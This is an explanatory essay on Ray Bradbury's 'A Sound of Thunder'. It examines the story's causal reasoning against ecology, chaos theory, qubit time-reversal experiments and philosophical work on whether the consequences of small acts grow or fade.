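# Ray Bradbury's "A Sound of Thunder": the crushed butterfly and the long-run effects of small acts

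## What happens in the story, and what theory of cause and effect does it state?

"A Sound of Thunder" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Ray Bradbury (1920–2012). A hunter travels sixty million years into the past, treads on a butterfly, and returns to a present with different spelling and a different president. Schools still teach the story, and philosophers have used it to ask whether the small things people do today affect the far future.

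"A Sound of Thunder" first appeared in *Collier's* magazine on 28 June 1952, according to the online database History of Information. Bradbury collected it in *The Golden Apples of the Sun* (1953) and *R Is for Rocket* (1962). Uchronia, a bibliography of alternate history, lists more than twenty other books that reprint it. The wording varies slightly between printings. In one, the tyrannosaur is "the most incredible monster in history"; in another, quoted by the blog Boat Against the Current (2020), it is "the damnedest monster in history".

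The idea that a small change in the past could have large effects predates Bradbury's story. ITTDB's *A Sound of Thunder*, an entry in a database of time travel fiction, cites William Tenn's "Me, Myself, and I" as an earlier example. Its compiler wonders, though, whether Bradbury was the first to make the small change the death of a single butterfly.

### The plot

*A Sound of Thunder* opens in 2055 at the office of Time Safari, Inc., where a man named Eckels pays ten thousand dollars to shoot a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Keith beat Deutscher in the presidential election the day before. Eckels and the clerk at the desk are both relieved, and the clerk thinks Deutscher would have brought "the worst kind of dictatorship". Tearle, in *A Summary and Analysis of Ray Bradbury's 'A Sound of Thunder'*, hears "Deutschland" in Deutscher's name. The story was published seven years after the defeat of the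 Nazis.

Five men make the trip: Eckels, two other hunters, the safari leader Travis and his assistant Lesperance. They stop sixty million years back, which is about six million years after the last tyrannosaurs actually died. A metal walkway called the Path runs into the jungle, and Travis forbids anyone to step off it. When the tyrannosaur comes out of the mist, Eckels loses his nerve. Travis tells him to walk back to the Machine, but he blunders off the Path on the way. The others kill the animal. Travis then sees the mud on Eckels's shoes and threatens to leave him behind, but settles for making him dig the bullets out of the carcass with a knife.

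Back in 2055, the office looks slightly wrong and the company's sign is spelled differently. Eckels finds a butterfly in the mud on his boot, "very beautiful and very dead". He asks who won the election, and the clerk laughs and tells him it was Deutscher. Eckels begs to undo what he has done. Travis raises his rifle, and the story ends with "There was a sound of thunder", repeating the phrase that introduced the tyrannosaur.

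### From one mouse to a lost civilisation

Travis states the story's theory of cause and effect before the hunt, when Eckels asks why he has to stay on the Path. He describes a chain of causes that starts with one dead mouse. He gives the steps but not the assumptions behind them, so the right-hand column below is inference.

| Travis's step | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- |
| One crushed mouse removes all its descendants, eventually a billion mice | The mouse would have bred, and no other mice fill the gap |
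| For want of ten mice, a fox dies | The fox has nothing else to eat and little margin |
| For want of ten foxes, a lion starves | Lions live on foxes, and no other prey will do |
| For want of a lion, insects, vultures and countless other creatures fall into chaos | The disturbance spreads outward and does not die away |
| Fifty-nine million years later a caveman finds no game and starves | The shortage lasts all that time and reaches the place where he hunts |
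| With him go ten sons, a hundred grandsons and a whole future nation | Nobody else's descendants settle the land and build something similar |

Foxes and lions did not live alongside tyrannosaurs, so Travis must mean this as an illustration. Even so, some steps are much weaker than others. Everything from the mouse to the lion could happen within a few years, and the caveman's death takes a few weeks. The jump from the lion to the caveman covers nearly all of the sixty million years, and Travis offers no mechanism for it.

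The caveman is the strongest part of Travis's argument, because Travis supposes that only a dozen people are alive in the world, and in a group that small one death matters. Travis says a billion people "yet unborn" die with the caveman. That figure is correct if each man has ten sons for nine generations, but the same arithmetic applies to the other eleven people.

### Testing the mouse

A fox will starve only if there are fewer mice, not just different ones. That makes the first step testable, since ecologists have often removed rodents and watched how the population changed.

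Where food or space limits a population, a death leaves more for the survivors, which then breed more, live longer, or move into the empty ground. *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling*, a 2020 review of killing wild animals to control disease, describes such regulation in most mammals and concludes that it can partly or fully offset the losses. In one case the review cites, newcomers replaced an entire population of deer mice within two weeks. Shang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is negative density‐dependent reproduction regulated by density‐induced stress in root voles?*, likewise treat falling reproduction at high density as an immediate feedback that stabilizes the population.

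Douglass, Kuenzi and colleagues (2003), in *Removing Deer Mice from Buildings and the Risk for Human Exposure*, tried something close to Travis's example of the killed mouse on a Montana ranch. Over one summer they trapped mice in sixteen outbuildings, killing every mouse they caught in four and marking and releasing those they caught in the other twelve. They caught an average of 13.8 different mice in each of the four buildings, against 5.8 in each of the others. Part of that gap is turnover, since each dead mouse made room for another to arrive and be counted. Still, the killing did not lower numbers in any building. In the Guinean villages of *Rodent control to fight Lassa fever*, poison did reduce numbers, but after thirty days of treatment the effect lasted only two to three months.

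Some evidence also supports Travis. Korpimäki, Banks and Klemola (2025), in *Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles*, review forty years of work in western Finland, where vole numbers rise and crash about every three years. Predators caused 99% of summer deaths among radio-collared voles, and none of the dead voles had obviously starved. To offset the losses, each surviving female needed at most 1.2 young every three weeks while numbers were rising, but she would have needed eleven during a crash, which nobody has observed. So the surviving voles can fail to replace the dead for a season or more.

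This supports Travis's argument less than it seems to. During a population crash, predators killed about 9% of the voles each day, a rate that halves a population in little over a week. A vole that someone stepped on then would probably have died soon anyway.

The fox is in less danger than Travis supposes. Generalist predators switch to other prey when voles run short, and the red fox is the most common generalist mammal hunting voles in the Finnish study area. Specialists such as the least weasel do decline nine to twelve months after their prey, but those prey populations have fallen a hundredfold or more, a far greater loss than the ten mice Travis's fox lacks.

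Travis's reasoning is stronger for animals higher up the food chain. According to *Survival of Eurasian lynx in the human‐dominated landscape of Europe*, adult lynx survival fell as hunting deaths rose, so a drop in deaths from other causes did not fully offset those from hunting. A dead lion might likewise leave a real gap. But Travis starts with a mouse, the animal in his chain that others replace most easily.

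A second experiment nearby in Montana complicates this verdict. None of the first fifteen mice that Douglass and colleagues caught had antibodies to Sin Nombre virus, which can kill people, but three of the later arrivals did. The buildings had as many mice as before, but the new mice differed in a way that mattered to human health. The failure of Travis's food chain therefore doesn't refute a broader theory that any difference at all can grow. Travis never states that theory separately, and nobody in the story explains how the butterfly's death changed the election.

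### What Travis admits he does not know

Eckels concludes that they had better not even touch the grass, and Travis agrees: "A little error here would multiply in sixty million years, all out of proportion." Travis then admits that the theory may be wrong and that people may not be able to change Time at all. Or they may be able to change it only in subtle ways. In his example, a dead mouse upsets the insects, a harvest fails much later, a depression and mass starvation follow, and the "social temperament" of distant countries shifts. He calls this subtle, though mass starvation is not a subtle effect. The change might even be as slight as a whisper or a hair.

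In Mind Matters' *A Sound of Thunder* (2025), a reviewer asks how the company could have found out that small changes matter. In the story, Travis tells Eckels that it hasn't: "We don't know. We're guessing."

Travis, the safari guide, only has to think the worst case possible to justify his precautions, because the harm they might prevent is so much greater than their cost. If nobody can change the past, the precautions waste some money. If changes stay slight, the precautions prevent little and still cost only money. But if errors multiply, one careless step could erase every nation and person in the history he knows.

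Travis uses this argument to justify his precautions, but the surest precaution is to stay in 2055, and a hunting trophy (here only a photograph) is a poor reason to run the risk. He knows that the government dislikes the business and that his firm pays "big graft" to keep its franchise, but he doesn't consider whether the trips should stop. He also talks as if a changed history must be a worse one. Nearly all his examples are losses, such as Rome and the Pyramids, though he allows that Asia might thrive while Europe stays forest.

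### The safeguards

Time Safari takes precautions as if errors multiply. The Path, made of anti-gravity metal, floats six inches above the ground without touching a blade of grass. The company sterilises the Machine, the Path, the clothing and the travellers' bodies, and everyone wears an oxygen helmet to keep modern bacteria out of the ancient air.

To choose the prey, Lesperance goes back beforehand and follows animals through their whole lives until he finds one that a falling tree or a tar pit is about to kill. He notes the second it dies, marks it with a red paint bomb, and times the hunting party to arrive no more than two minutes earlier. The animal would not have mated again, so by Travis's reasoning killing it removes no descendants. The hunters must remove their bullets, and they take no trophy because the insects, birds and bacteria that would have fed on the body must still get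 it.

Lerner (2012), in *float like butterfly sting like*, doubts that the safari company's precautions would work if small errors really did multiply. A dinosaur that dies seconds early may fall on butterflies it would otherwise have missed, and a floating path presumably pushes down on the ground with a force equal to its load. The Mind Matters reviewer adds that if killing a butterfly is enough to change the past, nobody could go there without changing it, and that somebody might fail to retrieve a bullet.

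Bradbury's story has more problems than either critic mentions. The dying tyrannosaur pulls down trees and tears up part of the Path, on which everything else depends. Nobody removes the red paint. When Travis sends Eckels back for the bullets, Eckels disturbs the birds and insects already feeding on the carcass. The clerk also says that six safari leaders and a dozen hunters died the year before, and it is hard to imagine that none of those eighteen men crushed an insect.

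If the effects of small disturbances multiply, every safari changes 2055. Eckels blames the butterfly because he finds it on his boot, but the fallen trees could just as well have caused the change. The safari's precautions make sense only if small disturbances usually have no lasting effect, and in that case crushing the butterfly should have been harmless too.

### What changed in 2055, and what did not

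The air has a faint chemical taint, and Eckels senses something wrong with the colours of the room and the sky. The sign now reads "SEFARIS TU ANY YEER EN THE PAST". Deutscher has won the election. The clerk, who had called the country lucky to have Keith, now calls Keith a "fool weakling" and admires Deutscher as "an iron man". Tearle writes that Deutscher has already turned the country into a fascist state, but the election was only the day before, so Deutscher can hardly have caused the new spelling.

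Much else is the same. The firm sells the same hunts from the same room, under a sign with the same wording. The same man, or very nearly the same man, sits at the desk and speaks ordinary English. The United States still held its presidential election on the same day, between the same two candidates.

The changed present looks most like the gentler chain of effects Travis described, which ends in a different social temperament. It looks much less like the errors multiplying out of proportion that he also raised, since the clerk and the candidates would then probably not exist.

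The plot also assumes that a traveller can change the past, which is separate from its assumptions about mice and butterflies. Physicists disagree about whether this is possible. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Physics of Ray Bradbury's "A Sound of Thunder"*, David Goldberg suspects that there is a single history in which the hunter had always crushed the butterfly, while others allow that the change might start a new branch of the universe.

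People often link the story to the phrase "butterfly effect", and the physicist Paul Halpern has taught it in a university class on the nature of time. The philosopher Arif Ahmed (2022) opened an essay with it, arguing that everyone alive is in the same position relative to the distant future as Eckels was to 2055. For example, a driver who runs a traffic light might spare a fly whose descendants bring a pandemic to Europe in 500 years. The comparison poses the greatest problem for consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Ahmed himself was criticizing longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines as the view that changing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time".

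## Is this the butterfly effect of chaos theory?

The story only partly fits the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitive dependence on initial conditions, in which two almost identical starting states of a system develop into very different ones. Travis's remark that a little error would multiply "all out of proportion" describes this fairly well, but his chain from the mouse to the caveman does not. Nobody has found evidence that the name comes from Bradbury.

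### Where the name came from

Scientists had the idea that small differences can have large effects long before they associated it with a butterfly. *Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed more than a century ago that people pray for rain but would think it ridiculous to pray for an eclipse. He attributed the failure of weather forecasts to small, unseen differences.

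*Sea gulls, butterflies, and grasshoppers* (Hilborn, 2004) traces the insects used to illustrate the butterfly effect back to a grasshopper. In 1898 the physicist W. S. Franklin wrote that a grasshopper's flight in Montana might turn a storm aside from Philadelphia to New York. In George R. Stewart's novel *Storm* (1941), a meteorologist remembers his professor saying that a sneeze in China may set men shovelling snow in New York. Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who did most to found the modern study of chaos, owned a copy of the novel. His own example, in 1963, came from a colleague who had objected that if the theory were right, one flap of a sea gull's wings would alter the weather forever. Lorenz replied that the latest evidence seemed to favour the gulls. Joseph Smagorinsky then used a butterfly in a 1969 paper on forecasting, which Lorenz read and forgot.

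The famous butterfly comes from the title of a talk Lorenz gave in Washington in December 1972, on whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. Lorenz was abroad that autumn, so the session's organiser, Philip Merilees, made up the title. Merilees knew about the sea gull but found a butterfly more appealing, and he liked the alliteration. His colleague Douglas Lilly thought that he himself had suggested the butterfly.

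A student told Hilborn about Bradbury's story in 1989. Hilborn asked Lorenz, who answered in May 1990 that he had not known of it. In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (1993) adds that Merilees had not known of it either. That leaves Lilly, who could not recall what had made him think of a butterfly, and Smagorinsky, whose source Hilborn does not discuss. Bradbury may have had an indirect influence, but there is no evidence that he did.

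Hilborn also writes that Lorenz "never used the phrase butterfly effect". Taken literally, this is wrong. In *The Essence of Chaos*, the first item in Hilborn's references, Lorenz discusses the expression, reprints the 1972 talk under the heading "The Butterfly Effect", and defines the term in the glossary as sensitive dependence. Hilborn may have meant that other people used it first, which seems to be true. Hilborn found the phrase in a 1984 textbook and in James Gleick's bestseller *Chaos* (1987). The Oxford English Dictionary has an example from 1979, according to *Does the flap of a butterfly's wings*, a page on the history of the phrase.

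### How a small error grows

Travis's speech follows the pattern of an old verse in which a shoe is lost for want of a nail, then a horse, and finally a kingdom. Lorenz mentions the verse to point out that people knew small events could have large consequences before chaos theory. What surprised people about chaos theory was that a system can follow simple, exact laws, with no chance involved, and still be impossible to predict far ahead.

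Lorenz came across this by accident. While rerunning a weather simulation, he typed in .506 where the computer had held .506127, a difference of about one part in four thousand, and got completely different weather. This probably happened a little before 1961, the year given in *Does the flap of a butterfly's wings*, since *Chaos at Fifty* (2013) reports that he mentioned the unexpected effect of rounding errors at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960.

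A system can magnify small differences without being chaotic. Lorenz asks the reader to imagine one in which a difference of one unit grows to a hundred, while a difference of a hundredth of a unit grows only to one. An observer who measures the starting state carefully enough can keep the final error in that system as small as necessary. In a chaotic system, a difference of a hundredth or even a millionth of a unit also grows to a hundred, but takes longer to do so.

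While an error is still small, it typically grows exponentially. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the usual formula:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the initial error, δ(t) is its size after time t, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is its growth rate. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of size Δ can therefore predict about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀) ahead. Because of the logarithm, even a huge improvement in measurement extends the forecast only a little.

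If the first error is one part in a billion and doubles at every step, it is about a thousand times larger after ten steps and about a million times larger after twenty. After thirty steps it has grown by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and is about as large as the quantity being measured. Halving the first error delays this by one step, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays it by about ten.

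*Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the doubling with a model called the baker's map. A baker stretches a square of dough to twice its length and half its thickness, cuts it in the middle and puts one half on top of the other. The distance between two neighbouring specks of flour doubles each round, until a cut separates them. If a computer stores a speck's position along the dough to 53 binary digits, each round uses up one digit, and after 53 rounds none are left. An exact formula gives the speck's position after any number of rounds, so the forecast fails only because nobody knows the starting position exactly.

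The dough also stays the same size, so the error must stop growing once it is as wide as the dough. This limit is part of what makes a system chaotic according to the lecture notes, which call a system unstable but not chaotic if two paths move apart forever. Travis's arithmetic, in which losses keep multiplying, has no such limit.

### Different weather, same climate

Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, the text of his Washington talk, estimated that small errors in the broad pattern of the weather double in about three days. By the early 1980s, better models had reduced the estimate to two days. At that rate, an error of one part in a billion would reach full size in sixty days. It would probably take less time, because errors in fine detail, such as the position of a cloud, double within hours. If a butterfly can alter the weather at all, most of the effect develops within a season, whereas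 Travis allows sixty million years for his error to grow.

Lorenz argued that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can set off a tornado, another can equally well prevent one, and that the same is true of every other butterfly and of the far stronger movements of larger animals, including people. He did not say that a butterfly causes tornadoes. He proposed that over the years such disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the order in which the weather happens. *Variations on chaos in physics* points out that people often forget this half of the talk.

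This is the distinction between weather and climate. We can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next year. In his book Lorenz imagines an alien creature that stirs up the whole atmosphere, a far bigger disturbance than a wingbeat. The pressure and winds would swing violently for a while. After a few weeks the weather would look normal again, but the sequence of calm and stormy days would differ from the one that would have occurred without the disturbance. Forecasters can even predict some features of the atmosphere in detail. High above the equator the wind blows from the east for about a year and then from the west for about a year, so they can often predict it a cycle or two ahead.

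If Bradbury's butterfly worked like Lorenz's, its death would have been as likely to keep a candidate like Deutscher out of office as to put one in. Travis doesn't consider this. The 2055 that Eckels returns to looks a little like new weather in an old climate, because the same election has a different winner. But the comparison assumes that human history has a climate, a general shape that it returns to after a disturbance. Philosophers who argue that the effects of small acts soon fade have to defend that assumption separately.

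Lorenz also left the question in his title unanswered. A butterfly's influence starts in a very small volume of air, and might spread only where the air is already turbulent. Brazil and Texas lie in different hemispheres, and a disturbance that can travel thousands of miles within one hemisphere may be unable to cross the equator. An experiment can't settle the question, because no one who disturbs the atmosphere can find out what it would have done otherwise. Lorenz therefore relied on computer models, which can simulate the same day with and without a disturbance. In Bradbury's story, Eckels can make this comparison himself because he sees the present both before and after the past is changed.

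### The "real butterfly effect"

In the doubling example, a forecaster can always predict one more step by halving the initial error. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that for some fluids, prediction fails after a fixed time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error", as Valadão and colleagues quote him. Some physicists call this the real butterfly effect.

Weather forecasts have a time limit because turbulent air has eddies of many sizes, and the small ones turn over faster than the large ones. An error in the smallest eddies spoils the forecast of the next size up in roughly the time those larger eddies take to turn over, then spreads the same way through each size up to the largest. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long to turn over. If the largest eddies take one day, the error needs about 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25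 + … days to reach them, and that sum never exceeds about 2.7, however many sizes there are.

Starting the error in smaller eddies therefore hardly delays its spread to the largest ones. If it starts in eddies whose width is that of the largest halved ten times, it takes 2.69 days to reach the largest. With twenty halvings, the error starts in eddies about a thousand times narrower still, but takes only 24 minutes longer.

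The limit is not quite absolute. Viscosity, the internal friction of the air, smooths out the smallest eddies, and below that size errors again grow exponentially. In principle, a small enough initial error would therefore still let the flow be predicted for longer. But by the formula that Valadão and colleagues give, extending the prediction by one turnover of the largest eddies in an ordinary wind would require an error that, written as a decimal fraction of the wind speed, has more than thirteen thousand zeros after the decimal point. The random motion of air molecules would swamp an error that small.

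Valadão and colleagues tested these ideas in a shell model, a simplified set of equations that represents eddies of different sizes but not their locations. Fuller weather models behave similarly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest errors in two physics-based models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so reducing them further helped less and less. They add that scientists still debate how far ahead anyone could predict the real atmosphere.

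The shell model can also roughly test whether a literal butterfly could change the weather. Valadão and colleagues started with a disturbance so small that viscosity damped it. It shrank at first, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, before it began to grow. They conclude that a single wingbeat could in theory change the weather, but that its effect may first fade until it is indistinguishable from the thermal motion of the molecules. That thermal motion may be enough to change the weather by itself. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak and Mailybaev, 2024) found that it was enough in simulations, but left open whether the same happens in real fluids. If it does, the travellers' breathing alone would have changed the weather.

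### Bradbury's plot with qubits

Two pairs of physicists have used qubits to model something like the story, and their results seem opposite. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit. Measuring it gives one of two results, say up or down, and usually changes its state.

Yan and Sinitsyn (2020), in *Recovery of Damaged Information and the Out-of-Time-Ordered Correlators*, prepare one qubit in a chosen state and let it interact with many others until information about that state has spread through the whole group. An intruder then measures the first qubit, which changes it and destroys its quantum links with the rest. Finally, the interaction is run in reverse. The first stage can be compared to the journey into the past, the measurement to Eckels stepping on the butterfly, and the reversal to the journey home.

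At the end they measure only the first qubit. If it started as up, it comes back as up three times in four. It would do so every time if nobody had interfered, and half the time if the information were gone. One run therefore recovers only part of the information, but they can work out the original state from the statistics of enough runs. In that sense Yan and Sinitsyn say that the local information is "essentially restored", unlike in Bradbury's story. A small test on an IBM quantum processor gave 75.3%, very close to the predicted 75%. When they simulated non-quantum spins and disturbed one in a similar way, they could not recover its starting state.

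Kourehpaz and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Time reversal of complex evolution on a quantum computer*, simulated a five-by-five grid of qubits, all starting as up, and drove them with regular magnetic pulses. After thirty periods they reversed the process and ran it for thirty more. They used two measures of the whole grid's state. Fidelity is the overlap between the final state and the first, and equals 1 if they are identical. Entropy measures how widely the state has spread over the possible arrangements of ups and downs. When the qubits were left undisturbed, fidelity returned to exactly 1 and entropy to 0. When the central qubit was flipped at the turning point, neither measure moved back toward its starting value. The curve they fitted puts the final fidelity at less than two in a million.

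These results don't conflict, mainly because the two pairs did different damage. Measuring a qubit and ignoring the result has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide whether to turn the qubit over. The reversal works perfectly when the qubit is left alone, but when it is turned over, the first qubit ends up random and is right half the time. Averaging the two cases gives the three in four that Yan and Sinitsyn found. Kourehpaz and Shepelyansky turned their qubit over every time. *Origin and Limit of the Recovery of Damaged Information by Time Reversal* (Cao and Scaffidi, 2020) gives a formula for the share of the information that survives thorough mixing, which is one half for a measurement and zero for an inversion. By the same reasoning, if Kourehpaz and Shepelyansky had measured the central qubit instead, the whole grid would have returned in about half the runs.

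Inverting a qubit is also the largest change anyone can make to it. When Kourehpaz and Shepelyansky instead put slight errors into all the pulses and couplings, the grid still returned to its initial state with fairly high fidelity. Their "butterfly effect of qubit" shows that a large error in one qubit can ruin the whole grid's return, whereas Lorenz claimed that an arbitrarily small difference can grow to full size.

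Neither study helps much in judging whether a crushed butterfly could change an election. Cao and Scaffidi attribute the partial recovery to the qubit having only two states. After a measurement, an object with a thousand states would keep only a thousandth of its information, and a butterfly has vastly more states.

The measures don't fit Bradbury's question either. Fidelity is too strict, because a 2055 that differed by one misplaced atom could score zero while Keith still won. (The entropy shows that the 25 qubits were mixed up far more than that.) Checking a single qubit is too narrow, since Eckels might find one thing unchanged in a world where everything else was different. The reversed leg of each experiment also retraces fixed steps, whereas in nature a fox can switch to other prey and a second mouse can take over an empty burrow.

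## Do the effects of a small act grow or fade?

A time traveller can change who exists just by making a noise. In *Ethical Puzzles of Time Travel*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein describes a case she calls Loud Arrival, in which a time machine arrives in the past with a bang and a woman named Suzy turns to look. Otherwise she would have noticed a man named Billy in a coffee shop, married him and had a daughter, Jane. Jane was alive in the present the traveller came from, but because of the noise she never exists.

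Bernstein argues that the risk of preventing someone's birth doesn't mean nobody should ever visit the past. Anyone who leaves the house or passes someone in traffic might also prevent a meeting between two people who would have had a child, and we don't think this makes it wrong to go out. The time traveller, unlike the driver, knows how history went the first time, but Bernstein thinks what matters is that neither knows what will happen instead.

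Bernstein argues that erasing Jane isn't murder in the usual sense, though it may still seem worse than failing to conceive a child because she had already lived. Jane feels no pain and nobody grieves for her, since she never existed in the new history. If Billy and Suzy have no duty to conceive every child they could have, the traveller has no duty to make sure they conceive Jane. Bernstein grants, however, that pressing a button so that Jane had never existed seems worse than not pressing it.

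This argument shows at most that the two risks are alike, but both could still be enormous. If Travis is right about the mouse, driving to work is as dangerous as going on the time safari. So Ahmed's comparison between Eckels and people alive today depends on whether the effects of an ordinary act keep growing.

### The bandit and the pedestrian

The philosopher James Lenman (2000) gave an influential argument that the effects of a small act grow. He imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's decision to spare her eventually leads to the deaths of Hitler's victims.

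Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021) opens with Travis's speech to Eckels. Shiller points out that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places for people of Angie's generation. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably ancestors of Hitler, and his birth depended on each of those ancestors just as it depended on Angie.

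Sparing Angie was an identity-affecting act, meaning one that changes which people are later born. The effects of such acts multiply because people who would not otherwise have existed have children, who have children in turn. Shiller estimates that the number of these people at least doubles, on average, in each generation. Starting from one person, thirty-three doublings give about 8.6 billion people, more than are alive today, and would take only eight or nine centuries. The doubling must slow once these people start having children with one another. But they also alter the lives of neighbours, customers and strangers, which spreads the change beyond their descendants.

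Even an ordinary act can have effects that grow. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been. They delay some people and let others through, and those people do the same to others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady, and much of it will matter more than whether she got across the road. Greaves expects the number of people affected to rise with each generation.

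Lenman's conclusion also needs a second step, since a world full of different people might still have much the same history. *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a 2009 handout from an MIT ethics course, includes among the possible replies that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. Bernstein mentions a novel with a similar idea, Stephen Fry's *Making History* (1996), in which time travellers prevent Hitler's existence, but a more competent Nazi leader emerges and wins the war.

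### Why the altered 2055 is too familiar

If Lenman and Greaves are right about births, the butterfly's death changes far too little in Bradbury's story. A disturbance that even slightly alters the weather also changes when animals meet and mate, and the animals of sixty million years ago included the ancestors of every human. Evolution might still have produced humans after such a change, but not the same ones.

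Bradbury keeps the clerk, Keith and Deutscher in the new 2055. Suppose, generously, that their parents still exist there and that each couple still has a child. Shiller estimates that two parents can produce about 70 trillion chromosome combinations, ignoring mutations and the smaller exchanges between chromosomes. The chance that all three couples have the same child as before is then about one in 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

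If the effects of a small act grow over time, the implausible part of "A Sound of Thunder" is that the election is still between Keith and Deutscher after the butterfly is crushed. Readers tend instead to find it far-fetched that a butterfly could change an election.

### Ripples on a pond

The view that the effects fade is older. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that an act has a prominent effect on a small area at first, and later only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". He thought that the further ahead we look, the more events depend on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose. J. J. C. Smart stated the view more confidently in 1973, comparing remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. Shiller uses the term "dissipation" for the claim that the effects of ordinary acts on the general shape of the future soon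 fade.

Moore offered the idea tentatively, and what we now know about conception counts against his reason for it. He assumed that if an event has many causes, no single one can matter much. But a child's conception depends on many earlier acts, and nearly all of them have to happen just as they did. If the parents had met a minute later, or one of them had stopped to tie a shoe, they would have had a different child.

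Greaves also rejects the idea that the effects stay large but the good ones cancel the bad ones, using the mathematics of random walks. Suppose that each effect of an act is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, independently of the others. The total typically gets further from zero as effects accumulate, in proportion to the square root of their number. It is about 8 units away after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Without any cancelling, the totals would be 100 and 10,000, so some effects do cancel, but far too few to leave the old lady's crossing as the main consequence.

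The total averages zero over all the ways the walk could go, even though any one walk probably ends far from zero. Shiller's defence of dissipation relies on a similar difference between what happens in one history and across many possible ones.

### Shuffling history

Shiller accepts that Richard's choice affects who is born. But suppose that some events are chancy, so that exactly the same past could lead to more than one result. Sparing Angie then leaves open a vast set of possible futures, and killing her would have left open another. Shiller argues that wars, republics and genocides occur in nearly the same share of the futures in each set. Killing Angie would rule out Hitler himself, since he needed her as an ancestor, but the chance of someone like him might hardly change. Likewise, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing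 any particular card.

Shiller measures the difference between two sets of chances by the probability shift, which is half the sum of the differences between the chances of each outcome. If a coin toss gives 60% heads and 40% tails, it differs from a fair toss by 0.1 on heads and 0.1 on tails, so the shift is 0.1. In Shiller's terms, a choice of breakfast cereal would have massive effects if it shifted the chances of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but not, at least on that account, if it shifted them by 10⁻²⁰.

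Shiller counts only outcomes of moral, social, cultural or political importance, such as the fall of a government. He excludes things like the gauge of railway tracks and the slogan of a soft-drink company. The respelled sign in Bradbury's story would presumably not count either, but the election of a dictator would.

Large random samples from the same population usually resemble it, and therefore resemble one another. Shiller claims that the futures an act leaves open are like a random sample of all the futures that were possible before. They aren't literally random, since the act and the laws of nature fix which ones remain, but the act affects the distant future only through countless coincidences, much as one die's position in a cup affects how all the dice land. If sparing Angie made a genocidal dictator more likely two thousand years later, it would have to do so across very different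 histories, including some in which the Persian Sasanian empire spreads across Africa and others in which an industrial revolution comes early to the East. Her descendants would be as genetically varied as anyone else's, so there is no reason to expect more tyrants among them.

### Two coins

Shiller also argues that later events can undo any bias an act introduces. One coin lands heads 98% of the time, and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone picks one of the coins and makes a hundred tosses, switching coins whenever a toss goes against the bias of the coin they are using.

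A toss matches the first coin's bias if there has been an even number of upsets so far, counting that toss. Each toss has a 98% chance of continuing the current direction and a 2% chance of reversing it, so the gap between the chances of a match and a mismatch shrinks to 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 of its previous size. The chance that toss *n* matches the first coin's bias is therefore

½ × (1 + 0.96ⁿ)

By Shiller's definition, the probability shift between starting with one coin and starting with the other is simply 0.96ⁿ.

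| Toss | Chance of matching the first coin's bias | Shift between the two starting coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 83.2% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 56.5% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 50.8% | 0.017 |
| 200 | 50.01% | 0.0003 |

The preprint of Shiller's article gives the shift at the hundredth toss as less than 0.01. That is correct compared with a fair coin, but the shift between the two starting coins is about 0.017. The error matters a little, because 0.017 is close to the 0.02 that Shiller calls massive in the cereal example. The principle still holds, because the shift halves about every seventeen tosses and is negligible after another hundred.

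However, the shift fades more slowly when the direction is less likely to reverse. If the coins were 99.9% reliable, the shift would still be about 0.82 after a hundred tosses. If they never landed against their bias, it would never fade. The example therefore supports dissipation only where there have been enough chances for the direction of history to reverse.

### Are there enough futures?

Shiller's remaining premise is that the sample is big enough. Even a random sample can mislead if it is small compared with the number of categories.

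Shiller estimates the number of categories by imagining that every second of an eighty-year life is scored from −2,000 to 2,000. That allows about 10¹³ possible totals for one life and about 10³¹ for a quintillion lives. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order led to a different future, one shuffle would have about 10³⁶ possible futures for every possible total. Counting societies with different features makes the number of categories far larger, but Shiller calculates that if everyone alive shuffled a deck each, the possible combinations of orders would outnumber those categories too.

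The large number of possible futures matters only if the chance events that create them can also change the outcome in question. If someone tossed the heads-biased coin once and then shuffled a deck, the toss would have 10⁶⁷ times as many possible sequels, but the chance of heads would still be 98%. Chance events can plausibly change the course of wars and governments, since leaders are born, meet and die partly by accident. But that is a claim about how history works, and we can't establish it by counting futures.

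### Does it need real chance?

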